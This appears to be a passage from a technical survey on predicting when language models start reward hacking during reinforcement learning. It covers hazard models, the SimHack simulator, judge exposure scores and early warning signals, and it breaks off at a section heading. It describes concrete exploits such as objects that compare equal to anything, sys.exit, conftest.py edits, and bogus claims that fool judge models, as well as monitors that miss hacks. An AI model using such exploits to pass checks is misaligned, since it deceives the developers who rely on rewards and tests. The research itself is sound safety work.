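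Lyu and colleagues also estimated how the hazard depends on exposure, the expected number of rewarded instances per step at the start of training. They used a Cox model, which compares hazards without assuming how they change over time, and treated the other exploits in a run as censored once one had taken over. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of exposure multiplied the hazard by 10.5, with an interval from 5.1 to 58.8. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, one unit means 2.7 times the exposure. If onset required only one reward, the hazard would also be multiplied by only 2.7, so the steeper increase fits onset requiring many.

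The Weibull distribution is a common choice for a hazard that changes with time. Its survival curve is

S(t) = e^(−(t/b)^k),

where b sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, rises if k is larger and falls if it is smaller. The best fit to the five runs has k ≈ 1.5 and b ≈ 192, so the hazard rises from 0.24% at step 20 to 0.81% at step 200. This makes the results only 1.4 times as likely as a constant hazard does, which is hardly a reason to prefer it.

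A two-stage model represents the process more directly by adding a random waiting time for discovery to a growth time. Suppose that discovery has a constant hazard and that growth always takes 35 steps, about as long as the earlier growth curve took to rise from the LeetCode baseline rate to one half. No run can reach onset before step 35. The five runs spent 655 − 5 × 35 = 480 steps at risk after that point, which gives a hazard of 3/480, or 0.63% per step.

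| Model fitted to the five runs | Median onset | Hacked by step 200 | Hacked by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 151 | 60% | 99% |
| Weibull | 151 | 65% | almost 100% |
| Waiting plus 35 steps of growth | 146 | 64% | 99.8% |
| Clustered onsets, some runs never hack | 105 | 60% | 60% |

The models agree closely at step 200, where there are data, so a good fit up to that point is no reason to trust any of their forecasts for step 1,000. A more flexible hazard doesn't solve the problem, because a Weibull hazard with k above 1 keeps rising forever, which makes it even more certain under that model that every run eventually hacks.

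Some evidence suggests that how long an exploit takes to appear and how fast it then spreads vary separately. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, self-praise appeared late and then spread fast, while the rewarded format appeared earlier and spread slowly. The format may have been hard for the model to produce. Even when told to use it, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 95% for self-praise. Two of their eight combinations of task and quirk never led to hacking, and the researchers suspect that those runs were too short. Each combination had a single run, so the differences in timing could partly be luck.

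Beigi and colleagues show how fast hacking can grow when a model already knows an exploit. They took a model that had learned to hack and trained it for 80 steps with a correct reward, which cut its hacking rate to 3%. After they restored the flawed reward, its hacking rate returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with about 164 steps the first time.

An exploit may already be growing unnoticed during the flat stretch at the start of a hacking curve, so the length of that stretch does not measure the waiting time. To separate the stages, experimenters would have to record both the step at which each run first rewards the exploit and the step of onset. That record would also help interpret the two clean runs in the example. If neither had sampled a rewarded hack by step 200, they could still discover the exploit, and longer training might well end in hacking. If both had rewarded dozens of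 hacks without hacking becoming more frequent, a model in which some runs never hack would be more plausible.

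## Predicting exploitation before training starts

The simplest way to predict exploitation is to sample answers from the initial model and measure the exploit's baseline rate, which is how often it appears. Common exploits should take over early and rare ones late. Prime Intellect's hidden words mostly followed this order, and the company concludes that the baseline rate affects how fast an exploit spreads but not whether it can. In coding experiments by Deng and colleagues, however, a policy with a higher baseline rate could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate.

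Both results make sense if exploits grow faster under some conditions than others. Under the simple growth curve, where k is the strength of reinforcement, an exploit that starts at 1% of rollouts with k = 0.1 takes 46 steps to reach half of them. One that starts at 0.1% with k = 0.2 takes only 35. The time depends on the logarithm of the starting rate but is inversely proportional to k, so doubling k can outweigh a tenfold drop in the starting rate.

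Prime Intellect compared its six words under one recipe, so fewer things could change k. For "silver", the time to one half ranged from 38 to 77 steps at the same baseline rate, depending on the visible score. Deng and colleagues likewise got very different onsets from one initial policy by changing the task order, the number of rollouts per problem or the learning rate. A baseline rate can help rank several exploits within one recipe, but not recipes that share an initial model, exploit and set of tasks, because they all have the same baseline rate.

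The rate also depends on which behavior the experimenter counts. In a second loophole that Deng and colleagues studied, the prompt shows a few example tests and the checker runs only those. Many early answers that pass only the examples are ordinary programs with mistakes. Answers with the example outputs written into the code are much rarer at first but eventually dominate. Counting both together would mostly measure the ordinary mistakes, which do not become more common. The researchers therefore count an answer as a hack only if it passes every example and none of the other tests.

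### Rates too low to sample

A long training run can find exploits that never appear in a test of the initial model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning campaign that generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. If an experimenter samples 100,000 answers beforehand and finds no exploit, the true rate could still be one in 33,000 by the rule of three. At that rate, 100 million rollouts would contain about 3,000 exploits.

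EleutherAI tried to estimate such low rates with importance sampling. The researchers began the model's reasoning with a few words that lead toward an exploit and checked whether the exploit followed. They then corrected for how rarely the model would have written those words itself:

estimated rate = average of [exploit follows] × p(opening)/q(opening).

Here p is the probability of the opening words under the model, and q is their probability under the process that supplied them. The estimate is unbiased if the process can supply every opening that the model might write, but in practice it was far too low. At the first checkpoint of GPT-OSS-20B, the estimate was three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in 10,000. Over a run of 51,200 rollouts, the first rate would produce practically no exploits and the second about 15.

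The openings steered the model toward deliberate cheating, so the method missed nearly all of the accidental exploits typical early on. Its overall estimate was off by more than a factor of six until the true rate reached about 7%, and by then sampling a hundred answers would have been enough to notice the exploit.

### Counting groups that succeed

Even if we know exactly how often the initial model exploits, we still have to turn that rate into a forecast for a training run. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) makes such a forecast for a useful action that the initial model rarely takes. Exploits should follow similar rules, since GRPO reinforces whatever earns reward.

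Their models have between 1.3 and 85 million parameters and play text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key opens a locked chest four times in five, but occasionally the lock has changed and only the other tool in the room, such as a hammer, works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers made this switch rare in the games the models first learned from. They can calculate the probability of each action exactly, so they don't have to wait for a rare one to appear in a sample.

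Let qᵢ be the probability that one attempt at problem i switches tools at the right moment and wins. Adding up the chance of at least one such success over all groups of N attempts in the planned run gives the expected number of successful groups:

E = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N].

This number, E, predicted how likely each of 400 runs was to learn to switch. About one in ten runs learned it when E was 10, half when E was 35, and nine in ten when E was 80. Most runs learned it either fully or not at all. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of nine test puzzles, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some of them. Two runs of the same recipe with E near 35 can therefore easily end differently, and E can't be used to predict which one will learn to switch.

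Counting individual successes works less well, because a second success in the same group adds little. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fixed the total at 102,400 rollouts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of four, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. This is compatible with the finding by Deng and colleagues that more rollouts per problem make hacking start earlier, because their larger groups also raised the total number of rollouts.

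The threshold of 35 does not carry over to other settings. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer doubled or tripled the number of successful groups a run needed, and dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, raised that number by about half. Model size made no detectable difference. A formula fitted to 13 recipes could predict the threshold for a held-out recipe within the range of the others, but not for one outside it.

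Forecasting whether a run will hack requires finished runs from a similar setting, to show how many rewarded hacks are enough for a run to learn the behavior. In the LeetCode experiments, a run of 200 steps contains 3,200 groups of 16 samples. At a baseline rate of 0.09%, the expected number of rewarded hacks, E, is about 46 if every attempt earns the reward and about 9 if one in five does. With a threshold of 35, the predicted chance of hacking would be better than even in the first case and roughly one in ten in the second, but all three unprotected runs hacked.

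### A simulator fitted to cheap runs

SimHack, which Deng and colleagues developed at Google Research and the University of Illinois, learns this from runs of a smaller model. It simulates how often a model solves each problem correctly, hacks it, or does something else. It doesn't simulate the model's parameters or produce text. A forecast has four steps.

1. The experimenter samples answers from the initial model and records the three shares for every problem. For the run_tests() loophole, this took 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems.
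2. The program looks up which problems the recipe schedules next and draws random rollouts for them. If a problem's shares are 20% correct, 1% hacks and 79% other, 16 simulated rollouts might contain three correct answers, one hack and 12 others.
3. These counts determine an update to the shares of all problems, including those that were not in the batch.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the planned end of training and notes the onset step. It then starts again with new random draws, 100 times in all.

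The result is a distribution of onset times for the recipe, not a single date. The update in step 3 is

S(t+1) ∝ α ⊙ S(t) + β.

S(t) holds the shares at step t. The symbol ⊙ means that each share has its own multiplier, and ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 100%. The multipliers α strengthen or weaken existing behavior, while β can add a behavior to a problem on which it was rare. Both depend on the rollouts drawn in step 2, so a hack drawn by chance can make one simulated run diverge from another.

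If α is 1.1, 1.5 and 0.95 for the problem with shares of 20%, 1% and 79%, and β adds one percentage point to hacking, the new values are 22%, 2.5% and 75.05%. These add up to 99.55%. After rescaling, hacks make up about 2.5% of answers, compared with 1.5% without β.

The actual program applies the update to log-odds, which keeps the shares between 0 and 100%, and smooths it over several steps. It also weights each rollout by its advantage, to imitate GRPO. SimHack gives each combination of problem and behavior a few numbers that describe how it influences others and how others influence it, and uses these to calculate how a hack on one problem affects another. With 992 problems and two behaviors that can spread, a table listing the effect for every pair of combinations would need 1,984², or about 3.9 million, entries for α and as many again for β.

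Deng and colleagues fitted these numbers to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, all with the same random task order, by choosing the values that made the observed behavior at each step most probable. They then simulated eight training recipes for Qwen3-4B, which is almost seven times as large. The inputs to each SimHack simulation were the larger model's initial shares and the planned task order, number of rollouts and learning rate. The simulations used no data from the target runs, whereas Beigi and colleagues forecast onset from checkpoints of a run already in progress.

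### How good the forecasts were

The researchers trained each of the eight recipes ten times to check the forecasts. For comparison, they also split each recipe's ten runs at random into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict the median of the other. They repeated this with 100 different splits. The table shows the average error as a share of the observed median.

| Recipe for Qwen3-4B | SimHack | Five real runs |
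|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, different from the fitted runs | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, same as the fitted runs | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

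SimHack also ranked the recipes better than the five real runs did. The rank correlation between predicted and observed median onset was 0.85 for SimHack and 0.67 for the real runs. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

The errors in the first row are probably zero because most or all of these runs were censored. If hacking had taken over in most of them, two groups of five real runs would be unlikely to have the same median onset in every split. Censored runs count at their final step, so all the medians would equal the length of training. If so, SimHack would have correctly predicted that hacking would not take over before training ended, but the row would not measure how accurately it dates an onset. Without this row, the average errors are about 12.9% and 26.9%. If its recipe also came last in every ranking, removing it would lower the rank correlations to about 0.78 and 0.50.

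SimHack still leads after this correction, even though it simulates a different model and is compared with real runs of the right one. Part of the reason is that the median of five runs is a noisy estimate, while SimHack draws on ten fitted runs and 100 simulations. But the median it has to predict also comes from five runs. If onset times were normally distributed, even someone who knew each recipe's true median would be wrong by about 19% on average (26.9% divided by √2). SimHack's error of 12.9% is lower than that, so with only seven informative recipes, luck probably helped.

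A developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over needs to know when the earliest runs reach onset, more than when a typical run does. The researchers therefore also predicted the step by which a fifth of runs had reached onset, and penalized late predictions four times as heavily as early ones. The average loss was nearly the same for SimHack (7.9%) and five real runs (8.3%). Without the recipe that puts the most-hacked problems last, the loss was lower for the real runs (5.5%) than for SimHack (6.9%).

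SimHack can save a lot of compute. The ten small runs took about 133 A100 hours, while five real runs for each of the eight recipes would take about 1,960. However, SimHack also needs about a million answers from the larger model to estimate its initial shares. That is as many rollouts as 20 LeetCode runs of 200 steps produce, though generating answers takes less compute than also training on them. Deng and colleagues treat this sampling as a one-time step but do not report how much compute it takes.

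### Choosing a task order

Once SimHack is fitted, trying another task order takes almost no compute. Deng and colleagues designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, used the simulator to pick four, and trained models with them. On average, these runs reached onset, the point where hacks make up half of the rollouts, 96.6% later than runs with four ordinary orders. Their models also solved 4.7% more problems honestly before onset. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

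Part of that delay may be due to the people who designed the orders. To measure what the simulator added, the researchers would also have to train models with the hand-made orders that it ranked poorly. The comparison group included an order with the easiest problems first, which made hacking start earlier, so the delay could be smaller when measured against a random order alone. Even with the delay, a developer who trains for long enough may still end up with a model that hacks.

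SimHack's β can also identify the problems from which hacking is most likely to spread. For the loophole with visible examples, the top-ranked problem asks how many ways a grid can be colored. The model's hack returned stored answers for the grid sizes in the examples and 0 for everything else. Such blatant shortcuts were not the most common failures, so a list of the problems with the most hacks could easily miss the problems that produce them. If β's ranking is right, removing a few top-ranked problems should delay hacking more than removing the same number of problems on which the model hacks more often.

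All of this requires a known exploit and a reliable detector. The detector supplies the labels for both the fitted runs and the initial shares. If the larger model discovers a hack that the detector labels "other", the simulation treats it as behavior that cannot spread. Rare hacks cause a milder version of this problem. If hacks make up 0.09% of answers and are spread evenly across problems, about 40% of problems will show none in 1,024 samples. SimHack replaces those zeros with a small positive number, so the forecast partly depends on that number. A new loophole also requires new data. To apply SimHack to the loophole with visible examples, Deng and colleagues refitted it to small runs with that loophole.

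### Which of fourteen exploits wins

SimHack predicts when one exploit will take over, while Lyu and colleagues predict which of several will take over first when a language model judges the answers. They base their forecast on each exploit's exposure, the number of times per step it is expected to be rewarded at the start of training. To estimate exposure, they first measure the judge's false-positive rate, the share of 471 math problems on which it accepts a nonsense answer as correct. They then sample the starting policy 4,000 times to measure its propensity, the share of its answers that consist of such nonsense.

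In one run, the policy claimed in 2.13% of its answers that an advanced algorithm had shown the answer to be correct, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. With 256 rollouts per step, that gives an exposure of 3.3. The policy claimed in another 0.59% of its answers that unnamed theorems proved the answer. The judge accepted this claim 90% of the time, but its exposure was only about 1.4 because the policy made it less often. The policy went on to exploit the algorithm claim, with onset at step 60. Someone who had tested only the judge would have predicted the theorem claim instead.

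The researchers tracked 14 such patterns in 36 main runs with seven judges. In all but three of these runs, they had planted each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples in an earlier round of training. They rotated these shares among three starting policies, so that a pattern was common in one and rare in another while the judge's false-positive rate stayed the same. A pattern took over in 12 runs.

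| Score | Winners predicted | Separation of exploited from other patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Accuracy of the judge | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The last column gives the probability, across the 24 runs with the four main judges, that a randomly chosen exploited pattern is scored as riskier than a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing would give 0.5. In 5 of the 12 runs, the winning pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

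The judge's accuracy predicted exploitation worse than guessing did because researchers measure accuracy on ordinary answers. One judge assessed 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, but it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, and policies trained on hard problems exploited it in all three runs. The model it was fine-tuned from assessed only 93.3% correctly, but it accepted a lone "{" on just 13% of problems and was exploited in only one of three runs on hard problems.

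The 12 successes are not entirely independent, because the runs began from only three starting policies. Lyu and colleagues partly addressed this with six more runs, each from a new starting policy. In each run they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners. They recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six runs, while the false-positive rate alone was wrong in four and propensity alone was wrong in two.

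The timing forecasts came from a line fitted to the winners of the main runs:

ln(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure).

The predicted onset step is therefore roughly 280 divided by the exposure. For the run with the advanced algorithm, this gives step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153. All six onsets fell inside their ranges, but all came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, because the winning patterns became common faster than in the runs used to fit the line. The line predicts roughly when a pattern will take over, but a developer who stopped training shortly before the predicted step would have stopped too late in all six runs.

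### Where exposure fails

In four further runs, the researchers blocked a single pattern with a rule, as a developer might after discovering it, and recorded a prediction of which other pattern would win. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three runs, while the false-positive rate alone did so in none. In the fourth, exposure ranked a fake system message first. The judge accepted that message 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers, so the message received barely more reward than an average answer and did not spread. The advanced algorithm pattern won, although exposure had ranked it third.

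Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that takes the competing reward into account. If q₀ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts at the start, the score is

propensity × (false-positive rate − q₀)/√(q₀(1 − q₀)).

The fraction estimates a pattern's advantage under GRPO. It is about 0.09 for the fake system message and 0.80 for the advanced algorithm, so each sample of the advanced algorithm pushes the policy about nine times as strongly. The score raised the separation in the main runs from 0.974 to 0.993, but in the failed case it still ranked a third pattern above the pattern that won.

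The same weakness appears on easy problems, where no pattern took over in any run, even with exposures as high as 9.4. Judges accepted 61% to 67% of answers to these problems early in training, compared with 19% to 23% on hard problems, so a rewarded exploit stood out less. On hard problems, the lowest exposure at which a pattern took over was 1.92. Of the 13 runs with a pattern at or above that level, 12 were exploited, and none of the eight runs below it were. The researchers derived this threshold from the runs with the four main judges. It correctly predicted whether a pattern would take over in eight of nine runs with three other judges.

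The forecast also covers only the first pattern to win. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the pattern that initially lost overtook the winner by step 300, although its starting exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5. Once the first pattern fills most groups, another can gain only if the judge accepts it more often. Blocking the predicted winner may therefore help less than repairing the judge. When the researchers blocked patterns that had won main runs, another pattern took over in each case, only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

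Without planting, the model's exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all 14 patterns. At that exposure, the fitted line would put onset after step 10,000, more than 30 times the length of these runs. This prediction is far outside the range of the data. Long before that step, the patterns could have disappeared from the model's answers, or an exploit outside the list of 14 could have taken over.

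## Warning signs early in a run

SimHack and the exposure score use only what is known before training, so they give every run of a recipe the same forecast. Once a run has started, researchers can also measure how its model is changing. A useful warning sign would differ between runs that will later hack and runs of the same recipe that never will. Researchers need runs of both kinds to show that a signal does this, but most of the available evidence comes from runs that hacked.

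### Three abilities that rise before hacking

Beigi and colleagues looked for a warning sign in what a model can work out about the tests that score it. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on about 3,200 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete suite with three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, call `sys.exit` to end the tests early, or add a `conftest.py` file, which changes how the testing software behaves. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on this suite and below 0.1 on a complete suite not used in training.

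The researchers tracked the model's ability to judge whether a solution does the task, to predict whether limited tests would accept it, and to explain how a wrong solution could pass them. They measured each ability in three ways. For the first two, two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave scores from 0 to 5 to the reasoning that the model wrote during training and to its answers to direct questions about a fixed set of solutions. The third measure used activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads a question. For each ability, the researchers subtracted the average activations behind low-scoring answers from the average behind high-scoring ones, and they could look for the resulting direction at any checkpoint.

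| | Step in activations | Step in direct questions | Lead over hacking (direct questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 | 137 steps |
| Predicting the tests' verdict | 43 | 47 | 117 steps |
| Reasoning about exploits | 96 | 103 | 61 steps |

Sustained hacking began near step 164. The reasoning text was a weaker source than the direct questions because it lacked about a third of the exploit explanations that the questions brought out.

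Activations seem to give the earliest warning, but a developer could not have used it during this run. Beigi and colleagues computed the directions at step 200, after hacking had taken over, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer would need directions from a previous run, and they report no test of whether those work on a new one. The directions do seem to affect hacking, since removing all three from the model's activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points. Removing them barely changed the model's coding accuracy on a separate test, but it also produced more ordinary failures.

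The name of the first ability is slightly misleading, because a confident mistake can earn a 5. The scoring rules reward a clear and specific verdict, and the judges do not see whether the solution works. At step 40, after this ability had passed its threshold, the model's reasoning still treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, that share fell to 14%, and in 74% of cases the reasoning identified the output as wrong.

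These signs also appear after the first hack, though before hacking becomes frequent. In an example from the paper, the model already uses the always-equal object at step 40, long before its exploit reasoning passes the threshold. Someone who knew what to look for could have found the exploit in the rollouts by then.

A falling pass rate on the complete tests was a warning sign that appeared at about the same time as exploit reasoning. The model's pass rate on these tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. During the fall, more and more solutions passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones. A developer with a good second test suite could have seen the gap between the two pass rates open before step 164, although the peak would have been recognizable only some steps after it occurred.

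### Does the score do more than count steps?

To forecast hacking, the researchers combined the three abilities into one score, the share of known hacks for which the model's answers to all three questions earn at least a 4. The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. When the score was near 0.15, hacking was more than 60 steps away, and when it was near 0.55, about 20. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and say that nearby thresholds give the same order.

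They also checked whether the score adds anything to the current hacking rate. They sorted 200 checkpoints from before onset by both measures and looked at the hacking rate 20 steps later:

| Combined score now | Hacking now below 5% | Hacking now in the middle range | Hacking now 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A model that rarely hacks but has a high score is therefore closer to a rise in hacking than one that already hacks fairly often but has a low score. However, the comparison controls only for the current hacking rate, not for the training step. Hacking stays rare for most of the run, so the first column probably mixes very early checkpoints with ones just before the rise. The score climbs during training, so the high-scoring checkpoints in that column are probably the late ones, and using the step number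 instead of the score might produce much the same column. In a single run, anything that rises steadily, even answer length, would appear to predict hacking.

A better test of the score would compare two runs of the same recipe that start hacking at different steps, such as 120 and 200. If the score gives 40 steps' warning of hacking, it should pass 0.35 at step 80 in the first run and step 160 in the second. If it passes 0.35 at step 124 in both, it only reflects how many steps the run has trained for.

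Beigi and colleagues do not report how many runs or seeds their forecast uses, but they mention trajectories averaged over runs, so there was more than one. Supplying 200 checkpoints before step 164 would take two runs if they evaluated every step, or about 13 if they evaluated every tenth step. They also do not describe any run in which the 14-billion-parameter model trained on the flawed tests and did not start reward hacking, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

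The run closest to clean used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which ended training with a score of 0.10 and a hacking rate of 8%, compared with 0.78 and 65% for the main model. The score can therefore differ between models, but a small model may simply be bad at answering the questions. An instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters had the highest score in the comparison, 0.82, yet hacked less (48%) than the other instruction-tuned models, so a threshold that works for one model could be wrong for another.

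### The rebound after a repaired reward

The researchers then copied the model near step 180, when it hacked in 40% of its answers, and continued training the copies with different rewards. One copy was the model that trained for 80 steps with the complete tests and then rebounded to a 25% hacking rate in 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps it took to reach that rate from the start of training. The complete tests had cut its hacking rate to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its combined score stayed around 0.73.

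They see the lasting score as consistent with this fast rebound, because the model could still explain the exploits while it wasn't using them. But the 3% of hacks that remained may be enough to explain the rebound. Under the second growth formula, derived for GRPO's normalization, an exploit that climbs from 3% to 25% in 22 steps would need about 162 steps to reach 25% from 0.09%, the baseline rate in the LeetCode experiments. Under the simple growth curve, it would need only 55. The paper does not give the initial hacking rate in this experiment, so it is hard to choose between the two explanations.

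An alarm based on the score would have stayed on throughout those 80 steps. If the complete tests had remained in place, the model would probably have kept hacking only rarely, and the alarm would have been false. But the flawed tests returned, so the alarm turned out to be correct.

Other copies of the model were trained on tests with two of the three loopholes closed. Their hacking shifted to the remaining loophole, and their ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before their use of it did, a much shorter lead than the first time.

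### Signs in answers, logs and gradients

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for a chosen quirk. In the first 60 steps, before any of their runs had hacked, they measured a possible warning sign, the ratio of the quirk's odds in good answers to its odds in poor ones. If the quirk appears in 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones, this odds ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9), or 2.25. When the ratio is above 1, training the model to give good answers should also make the quirk more common.

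| Quirk and task | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise, health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Format, following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words, health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Friendly tone, health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words, following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

Quirks with higher ratios mostly took over sooner. The rank correlation is −0.83, but with only six runs, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The ratio is also unstable; for the format quirk, it fell from 1.01 after 30 steps to 0.86 after 60. In two other runs, the model never hacked, but the paper gives no ratios for them, so it is unclear whether their ratios differed. Each run rewarded a different combination of quirk and task, so the ratio may rank quirks but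 not distinguish between two runs with the same quirk.

The same researchers tested programs that search training logs for the onset of hacking. The most accurate, a language-model agent that chose which steps to inspect, was off by 20 steps on average. But it worked from the whole log, including everything after onset, so it was dating the hacking after the fact. A simpler monitor, which read the model's reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps, missed three of the six hacking runs. In one self-praise run it put the onset 146 steps too early, though it may have found a real early sign, because it had flagged answers that described themselves as compliant. An auditor based on Claude Haiku was 302 steps early in the other self-praise run, but it flagged longer answers, which was the wrong quirk. It might well have raised the same alarm in a clean run, but the test did not include the two clean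 runs.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, use the gradient of each answer, which is the direction in which an update would change the model to make that answer more likely. They compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers and sort the answers into two clusters. A strong language model then labels 16 examples from each cluster, and the method treats the cluster with more honest examples as honest and the other as hacking. On math problems with the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, this flagged hacked answers from the earliest checkpoints, well before hacking became dominant around step 20. But hacks were already common by step 5, when they made up about 64% of one cluster and 20% of the other. Because the method always labels one cluster as hacking, it would still flag answers in a run without any hacks.

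In the same math experiment, the gap between measured and real performance was visible partway through the run. At step 10, the model answered 42.0% of test problems correctly with the disguised answer in the prompt, but only 30.5% counted as truly solved. By the end of the run without an intervention, these figures were 67.9% and 5.7%. Such a gap can reveal hacks that nobody has thought to look for, but it appears only after hacking has begun. Reward variance is an even later signal. In Prime Intellect's experiments, it peaked within two steps of the point where half of the responses used the hack.

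Some internal signals warn of a hack within a single attempt, not many steps ahead in a run. Without using any examples of hacking, *Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies a state in the model's activations that precedes a hack and grows with the number of failed attempts at a task. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier on the activations of one normal model and one that had learned to hack from examples, then applies it to other models as they write. The normal model provides a clean comparison, but the experiment includes no reinforcement learning run, so it doesn't test whether the classifier can predict when hacking will begin in one.

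Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow bad behavior, and research on it gives mixed evidence about early signs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learned to write insecure code from examples, and on average 93% of that learning came before the broader misalignment appeared. The table behind this average lists only combinations of model and seed that became misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds limited evidence that emergent misalignment has stable internal signatures, and attributes one apparent effect, an almost immediate recovery, largely to differences in the length of the training answers.

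### When most alarms are false

Even a good signal can be wrong most of the time if few runs hack. Suppose that a signal gives an alarm in 90% of runs that will hack and in 10% of runs that won't, and that 5% of runs hack. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 will hack, and the signal catches 45 of them. It also gives an alarm in 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are right, or 32%. The same signal does much better where hacking is common:

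| Runs that hack | Alarms that are right | Runs that hack despite no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 93% | 14% |

A detector's published accuracy can be misleading when hacks are rarer in practice than in the test. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) reports that, across 15,247 training episodes, 78.4% of a detector's alarms were correct and it caught 81.7% of hacks. If half of those episodes contained hacks, only 16% of the same detector's alarms would be correct in a setting where 5% of episodes do. The reported figures are also per episode, so they do not show how often a whole run would trigger a false alarm.

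The 10% in the example is the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, and each check during the run is another chance for one. If a developer made 20 independent checks, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, 88% of clean runs would have at least one false alarm. Keeping the rate for the whole run at 10% requires a rate of about 0.5% per check. In practice, the results of checks on the same run are correlated, so the problem is usually smaller.

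An alarm that is right one time in three can still be useful if responding to it takes little work, such as reading a few hundred rollouts. A developer could also discard every run with an alarm. In the example with 5% hacking, this would throw away 14% of runs and reduce the share of hacking models among the rest to 0.6%. Using the alarm becomes riskier if the developer also trains against the signal or keeps adjusting the recipe until the alarm stays off. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that measures used in this way come under optimization pressure. The recipe may then produce hacks that the signal misses.

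Measuring the false-alarm rate takes many clean runs. Even if a signal gives no false alarms in ten of them, the exact 95% interval includes rates up to 31%. Hacking runs are harder to collect when only 5% of runs hack, since getting 20 of them would take about 400 runs, or 19,600 A100 hours at 49 hours each. A recipe such as the easier LeetCode problems, where six of ten runs hacked, would supply both kinds with much less compute. But its clean runs may have come closer to hacking than those of a safer recipe, so they may trigger more false alarms.

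Deng and colleagues have collected data that would suit a first test. They recorded the rollouts, rewards and detected hacks at every step of 325 runs, about ten for each of 33 recipes, and they plan to release the data. Anyone could then compare runs of the same recipe at the same step and check whether those with more rewarded hacks so far reach onset earlier. Testing direct questions or activations as warning signs would also require saved copies of the models.

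## Planting an exploit, raising its rate and extrapolating back

Experimenters need runs that hack to test a warning sign or to find out what hacking does to a model. If only 2% of a recipe's runs discover the exploit, they need 50 runs on average to see one discovery. They can avoid the wait by planting the exploit, which means giving the model knowledge or examples of it in advance so that most or all runs find it.

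As long as harm occurs only in runs that discover the exploit, its probability is a product:

P(harm) = P(discovery) × P(harm given discovery)

The probability that a run ends in harm is the probability that it discovers the exploit times the probability that harm follows discovery. Harm can mean that the finished model relies on the exploit, or that it also misbehaves in other ways. Planted runs can estimate only the probability of harm after discovery. Suppose that five of ten planted runs end in harm, which gives an exact 95% interval of 19% to 81%. If the probability of discovery without planting could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, the overall probability of harm could be anything from 0.02% to 8%. More planted runs would narrow the 19% to 81% interval but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about discovery. The estimate is also useful only if planting doesn't change the probability of harm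 after discovery, and several experiments suggest that it can.

### Ways to raise the rate

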